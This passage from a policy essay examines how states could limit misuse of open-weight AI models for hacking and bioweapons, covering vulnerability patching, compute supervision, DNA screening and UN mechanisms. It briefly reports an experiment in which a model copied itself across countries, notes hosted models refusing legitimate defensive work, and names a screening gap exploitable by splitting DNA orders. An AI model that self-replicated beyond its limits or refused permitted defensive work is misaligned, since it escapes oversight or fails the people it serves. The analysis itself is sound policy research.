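The baseline value of μ is 2.5 a year, so the work takes almost five months on average. At that rate, a two-week head start like the one Z.ai gave its security partners before publishing GLM-5.3 succeeds 9 percent of the time. A two-month head start succeeds 32 percent of the time, and a one-year head start 70 percent. An unlimited head start raises the success rate only to 72 percent.

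Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest test so far. About 50 organisations received Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found more than 10,000 serious flaws within two months. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries, but estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 less than three months later.

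Repairs went much more slowly than discovery. The security company VulnCheck examined Anthropic's public record five months into the project and found that only 9.8 percent of the flaws had reached a software maintainer and only 202, or 0.8 percent of the total, had been fixed. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) had already complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. The record may miss repairs that members made quietly to their own software, but Commey's baseline, which implies that 65 percent of defenders finish their work within five months, still looks far too optimistic for flaws of this kind.

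These delays weaken the claim that withholding weights is what holds defenders back. If defenders already know of more flaws than they can repair, publishing the model helps them less than the access figures suggest, while an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. Wider access could still speed up repairs if it brought in more people to write and test patches. Z.ai makes that case and offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. It says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but finding flaws was already fast.

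### What nobody has measured

The rates in Commey's model are assumptions, and the paper lists six quantities needed for a real decision. The table shows these quantities alongside the existing evidence.

| Quantity | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated attackers to get a substitute by any route | Measured lags for published models; almost nothing on secret theft |
| Time and cost for defenders to get one that they may legally use | Scattered examples |
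| Time from access to working protection | Project Glasswing's record, for software flaws only |
| Number of attackers who depend on public release, and the harm they would do | No reliable estimate |
| Extra protection from having many more defenders take part, and the relative cost of attack and defence | Counts of flaws found, but few of flaws repaired |
| How often hosted models refuse legitimate defensive work, and how quickly a provider can lift the block | The Hugging Face incident |

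The number of opportunists matters most for a release ban because it can delay them longest. Researchers could start with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates the harm from different classes of attacker without AI and then the increase when they all use it. To apply this approach to a release, researchers would have to compare attackers who have only hosted access with attackers who also have the weights. Commey's model assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, so they would also need to allow for events that help everyone at once, such as a foreign release that reaches attackers and defenders on the same day.

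### What states could ask for before joining

Most states that might join a release ban would count as defenders in these calculations, because they have banks, hospitals and power grids to protect and no frontier developer of their own. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) reported in June that most governments and central banks had no access to the new hacking models and could come to depend on American companies for their security. FinDev Gateway's *FinDev Guide* (2026) adds that it was unclear whether any protection would reach the small lenders and mobile-money operators that serve poor people in developing countries.

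Such a state could reasonably make its support conditional on early access for its own defenders. It would also need some assurance that the access would last, because a few weeks without it is a long time for a bank under attack. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, reported that Anthropic cut off two of its most advanced models on 12 June 2026 after the American government ordered it to block all foreign nationals. Washington lifted the restriction about three weeks later, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

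Commey suggests two safeguards for emergencies. A provider could let identified responders work with real attack material in a closed environment that records everything they do, or a critical organisation could keep a vetted model on its own machines without publishing it. The second option also protects the organisation against losing access for political reasons, but it carries a higher risk of theft.

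A ban on releasing the weights of models that help with biological weapons could last indefinitely, since few defenders need them. For models that help with hacking, members could ask for a ban that ends when defenders have tested and installed the most important patches, or by a fixed date at the latest, so that the developer states cannot extend it for commercial reasons. Early access and patches would have to reach defenders in many more countries than those bound to withhold weights, including some that never signed the agreement, because attackers can enter a member's network through a foreign supplier's unpatched software.

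## What can be asked of the states where released models are run?

Even if a dangerous open-weight model is already on thousands of private machines around the world, an attacker still needs chips to run it, a poorly protected target and, for some attacks, materials to build a weapon. Governments can act on each of these, but some measures work only if nearly every state adopts them, while others work even if only one does.

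| Point of control | What a state would have to do | How many states | Effect of one absent state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large clusters and cloud companies | Register large sites; make companies identify customers who rent many chips | About 30 with suitable clouds, and any others with many chips | Attackers can rent there until its chips wear out |
| Websites that host weights | Order them to remove the files | Perhaps a dozen | Casual users can find the model again |
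| Suppliers of synthetic DNA | Make them check customers and orders | Every state with a supplier | Serious if attackers know which supplier to use |
| Criminal law | Punish misuse; prosecute or extradite suspects | Ideally all | Suspects gain a refuge, but other states can still punish people within reach |
| Defence of likely targets | Repair software, keep backups, prepare for epidemics | One, to protect itself | Mostly hurts the absent state |
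| Small models on private machines | Search homes and offices | All | Defeats the measure, which would miss many copies anyway |

### Large clusters and private machines

Supervision is most practical for very large models used on a large scale. One user ran Kimi K3 on sixteen H200 chips and produced nearly 13 million tokens a day. At that rate, an operation that needed a billion tokens a day, perhaps to attack thousands of companies at once, would take about 1,260 chips. The chips would draw about a megawatt and cost about $60,000 a day to rent at $2 an hour each. A skilled operator would get more tokens from each chip but would probably still need hundreds of chips. Few people own that many, and anyone who rents them leaves a record of contracts and payments.

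A state could require cloud companies to identify every customer who rents more than a set number of chips, and to keep records for the police. Checking which model a customer is running is harder. A company that rents out bare machines would have to search the customer's files, and few banks or hospitals would accept that.

Gomes's paper counts only 30 countries that have public cloud regions with the necessary chips, so these duties would not have to bind every state. The largest installations are even more concentrated. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites the UN scientific panel's estimate that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. If a state with a cloud industry stayed out of the agreement, attackers anywhere could rent machines there,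 even after the members stopped selling it chips.

None of this helps much with small models. The Qwen model that copied itself from Canada to three other countries in Air and colleagues' experiment ran on a single chip. Toner is pessimistic about using controls in a chip's built-in software to stop terrorists, though she thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States and China on advanced AI. Because smaller machines can soon run models with the same abilities, supervising clusters can delay the misuse of a particular ability but cannot prevent it permanently.

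### Bans by country of origin

Some American measures depend on who made a model. The US government has restricted some purchases of Chinese models, and Semafor reports that it has threatened sanctions against Chinese AI companies. The China technology expert Samm Sacks objects that safety depends on who owns and operates the server a model runs on.

A state can adopt an origin ban on its own, and may have good reasons to, such as avoiding dependence on a rival's suppliers. But the ban would not remove a dangerous ability. Criminals would ignore it, people elsewhere could still download the weights, and an equally dangerous American open model would remain legal. The ban would also be hard to enforce, even against honest companies, because a model's origin is easy to lose track of after several rounds of fine-tuning.

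Bans could also hurt defenders such as Hugging Face's staff, who relied on a Chinese model to investigate a break-in at the company. Many governments would be reluctant to join a ban because, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), they face difficult choices between proprietary American systems and Chinese open-weight models.

### Checks on synthetic DNA

Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which can refuse suspicious orders. On 5 November 2026, the US government made voluntary guidelines mandatory for researchers with federal funding (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). These researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers, who must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days.

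Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but found several gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT noted that suppliers only have to check sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy leaves out benchtop machines already in use, and that people can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. The standards agency NIST has a lot of work to do in a short time and may not get enough money for it.

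The policy also leaves out researchers without federal money. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had already introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act* in January 2026. According to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, the bill would require every company that sells synthetic DNA to American customers to run checks, with audits and test orders to see whether the checks work.

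A rule of this kind could spread without a treaty. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may start screening to keep access to the American market. The United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand have similar initiatives. A supplier with no American or European customers would have less reason to screen.

How much harm that supplier could do depends partly on whether attackers can find it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) want more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. They also want policies and disclosures to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through. Suppose 80 percent of a large number of companies screen and never miss a dangerous order. An attacker who picks a company at random has a 20 percent chance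 of getting an order filled. If the attack needs three orders from three different companies, the chance of getting all three filled is 0.8 percent. But an attacker who knows of one company that does not screen can buy everything there.

One state outside the agreement with a well-known careless supplier could therefore undo much of the other states' work. Customs officers might intercept some parcels, but the attacker could build the weapon in that state instead, and a contagious disease would spread beyond its borders.

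### Binding every state at once

Criminal law has a similar weakness, since suspects can take refuge in a state that will not prosecute them. The UN Security Council faced this problem with weapons of mass destruction after the attacks of September 2001 and the discovery that the Pakistani physicist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. The treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons had different members and rules. In April 2004, the Council imposed new duties on every UN member rather than wait for every state to sign all the treaties.

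The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540 (2004)* forbids states from supporting any non-state actor, such as a terrorist group or a smuggler, that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must pass and enforce laws against making, acquiring, transporting or using these weapons, and against attempting, assisting or financing any of these acts. They must also secure related materials, guard their borders and control exports. The Council adopted the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind all members when it finds a threat to international peace.

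A Council resolution needs nine of fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States, so a few governments can create duties for all 193 members. Some states thought this went too far. According to the Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, India asked "who will monitor the monitors?" and objected that the Council was legislating for the whole world.

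The resolution already applies to part of the AI problem. It requires every state to prohibit people from making biological weapons, whether or not they use a downloaded model. A state might also be able to treat some weights as "related materials", since the definition includes technology on national control lists that could help someone design such a weapon. But the resolution does not require any state to put weights on its list, and it does not cover hacking. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* notes that a UN convention on cybercrime opened for signature in 2025. However, a convention binds only the states that join it.

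Most states have reported on how they implement Resolution 1540, but a report shows only which measures a state says it has taken. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026) counts 185 states that have submitted a first report and 157 that have named a contact person. The Security Council asked for first reports within six months, yet in 2024 the UN committee overseeing the resolution was still writing to the eight states that had not submitted one. In one survey, researchers reached the contact persons of 105 states and got 34 replies. Many respondents found reporting difficult or were unclear about their role.

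The Council gave the committee little power to do more. The resolution provides for no sanctions, and the committee's experts cannot approach a state unprompted. Countries with small administrations struggle to decide which of many overlapping duties to handle first. In March 2026, only six of the nine expert posts were filled. Russia wanted the committee to direct the experts strictly, while the United States wanted it to supervise them less.

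A resolution on AI similar to Resolution 1540 could oblige every state to punish catastrophic misuse, make cloud companies identify large customers and require checks on DNA orders. The record of Resolution 1540 suggests that most states would report new laws within a few years but enforce them unevenly. Uneven DNA checks would still make an attack riskier to attempt. A law against running certain small models would achieve less, because the police would rarely know where to look.

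### Protecting the targets

A state can protect its own hospitals, banks and power grid without anyone else's agreement. The American executive order of June 2026, for example, told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse that helps companies work together to find and fix software flaws. States that neglect these protections mainly endanger themselves, although an attacker can use their machines to reach others, as in the experiments with worms.

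Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, call measures of this kind adaptation. They mean anything that reduces the harm from AI while taking as given which abilities exist and who has them. They divide it into three kinds, with a terrorist cyberattack on infrastructure as one example:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use less likely, for instance through agreements to track and prosecute cyberterrorists.
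- Defence makes the attack less likely to succeed, for instance by finding and patching flaws with AI.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, through backup power for hospitals, compensation, and drills for restarting the electricity grid.

Avoidance often depends on other states, because the attacker may be abroad, but a government can carry out most defence and remedy measures at home. Biological attacks are a partial exception, because although a state can stockpile masks and prepare to produce vaccines quickly, it will have less warning if the outbreak begins in a country that does not look for new diseases.

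### The adaptation buffer

All this takes time, and Toner calls the time available the adaptation buffer. The buffer for an ability starts when frontier models make it clear that attackers will soon have it, and ends when models with the ability are widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of such models or by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier. Toner praises companies that aid this forecasting by testing how much their models help people make biological weapons. When she wrote, she thought the buffer had already begun for the ability to help novices create known pathogens.

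The buffer for hacking in 2026 lasted less than five months, from the announcement of Mythos Preview to the release of GLM-5.3. Project Glasswing's public record shows hardly any repairs in that time. The American DNA policy needs more than twice as long to take full effect, even though a government can introduce it by decree. At this pace, governments can start adapting during a buffer of a few months but can't finish.

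In the situation assumed here, the buffer for the released model's abilities has already ended. States would be finishing overdue work on those abilities while a new buffer ran for the next dangerous one.

Toner admits her strategy might fail. If several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and the possibility of losing control of superintelligent systems, she writes, "I don't particularly like our chances." Even a single threat could cause huge damage if the buffer were too short or the defences too hard to build. There might be no buffer at all if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking.

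Bernardi and colleagues have similar doubts. British society took decades to act against smoking after the dangers were widely understood, and AI is moving much faster. A late response may also be unable to undo some harm. They present adaptation as a complement to controls on AI models, not a replacement.

### Is resilience cheaper than restriction?

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan go further in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, arguing that investing in resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, is far less burdensome than enforcing nonproliferation. Like Toner, they expect controls on access to become more demanding over time. They add that if one technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, the controls would fail, and a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

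They object to three features of what they call extraordinary interventions. Such measures restrict activity before anyone has shown harm. They limit the freedom of companies and ordinary users because a few other people might commit crimes. And they often rely on emergency powers, which avoid normal democratic control. A measure with more of these features needs a stronger justification.

Their main historical example is computer security. Programs that search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone has been able to download them. Defenders used them too, often with better access than attackers had to the systems being tested. Software became safer without governments having to ban the tools.

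Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that this history was painful, and that for a time 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI, and accept that restricting access to advanced models might help in the short run. Resilience also requires action from many more people than restriction does. Congress has to provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and thousands of organisations have to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that the US government is currently good at this, and think its weakness partly explains why bans look attractive.

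Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about cost is plausible for hacking, where better security also protects against ordinary criminals, but they give no figures. Resilience also moves much of the cost from AI companies to taxpayers and the organisations under attack, and a poor country may be unable to pay. The argument is weaker for biological weapons, since a single failure could cause a pandemic. For these, they propose blocking the later steps of an attack, with better checks on DNA orders and tracking of dangerous materials. Those checks depend on foreign suppliers, so this part of resilience needs international cooperation as well.

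Efforts to restrict AI models can compete with resilience for money and attention. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that trying to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert resources from upgrading vulnerable computer systems. Once a model's weights are public, restricting it can no longer achieve much, so it is easier to choose resilience.

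### Would cooperation between the United States and China be enough?

Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have organised unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts on AI and national security. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, four participants discuss whether the two countries could work together to prevent misuse.

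Kyle Chan, whose essay opens the exchange, makes three proposals:

- The two countries could agree on common safety guidelines for AI models, so that criminals cannot simply switch to the country with weaker safeguards.
- They could exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, including their methods and likely aims.
- They could set up a hotline for crises, which would help if a terrorist group disguised an attack to look as if the other government had launched it.

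The first proposal would do little about a model whose weights are public, because users can remove its safeguards. The other two do not depend on controlling the model and need only two states to begin, though the information would be more complete if other states contributed.

Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these steps but doubts they are enough. Computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors can look for in nuclear arms control, and states have never agreed on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. O'Hanlon suggests screening users of advanced DNA synthesis equipment.

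Qi Haotian argues that an attacker's model is only part of the danger. AI help with biological design is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly overseen and materials cross borders easily. Many developing countries are exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the means to enforce rules against it. Qi therefore wants cooperation between the United States and China to include technical assistance for other states, and warns that broad limits on the spread of AI could widen the technology gap.

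Zheng Lefeng argues most directly that an agreement needs more than two countries, calling cooperation between the United States and China "a necessary—but far from sufficient—condition". Controls on nuclear weapons relied on scarce materials, duties on each state to regulate its own companies and citizens, and broad agreement that nuclear terrorism is unacceptable. AI has no similarly scarce ingredient, because models and chips are spread across ordinary businesses. Attackers can look for the least regulated system, so if a rule binds only two countries, they can still use systems in many others. Zheng proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on red lines first, take them to regional and global forums, and work through the UN to clarify each state's responsibility for preventing misuse.

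Zheng's claim is right for DNA suppliers and criminal suspects, who can be in any country. It is too strong for operations that need thousands of chips, since the United States and China have most of the world's large clusters. Cooperation between the two is useful for defending likely targets but not strictly necessary, because other states can repair their own systems without it.

### Where the UN talks stand

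The UN has begun to discuss AI with all its members, but the talks have not produced binding duties. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The dialogue resulted in a summary by the co-chairs. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most other groups gave priority to safety. This suggests that many states would want help in return for new duties.

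The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The UN scientific panel has a three-year mandate and will publish another report before that session. Its co-chairs chose not to recommend policies because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). These proposals mainly concern the companies that build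 AI systems, and do not specify what a state without such companies would have to do about models already in circulation.

The Security Council could take up that question when it reviews Resolution 1540, which it must do by December 2027. The United States, China and Russia would each have to support a new resolution or at least let it pass, because each has a veto.

Participants in the Barbados summit also proposed that governments, businesses and charities give poorer countries access to shared regional pools of AI chips. The pools' operators could identify their users and keep records, so the pools could give states both a reason to accept deployment duties and a practical way to carry out some of them.
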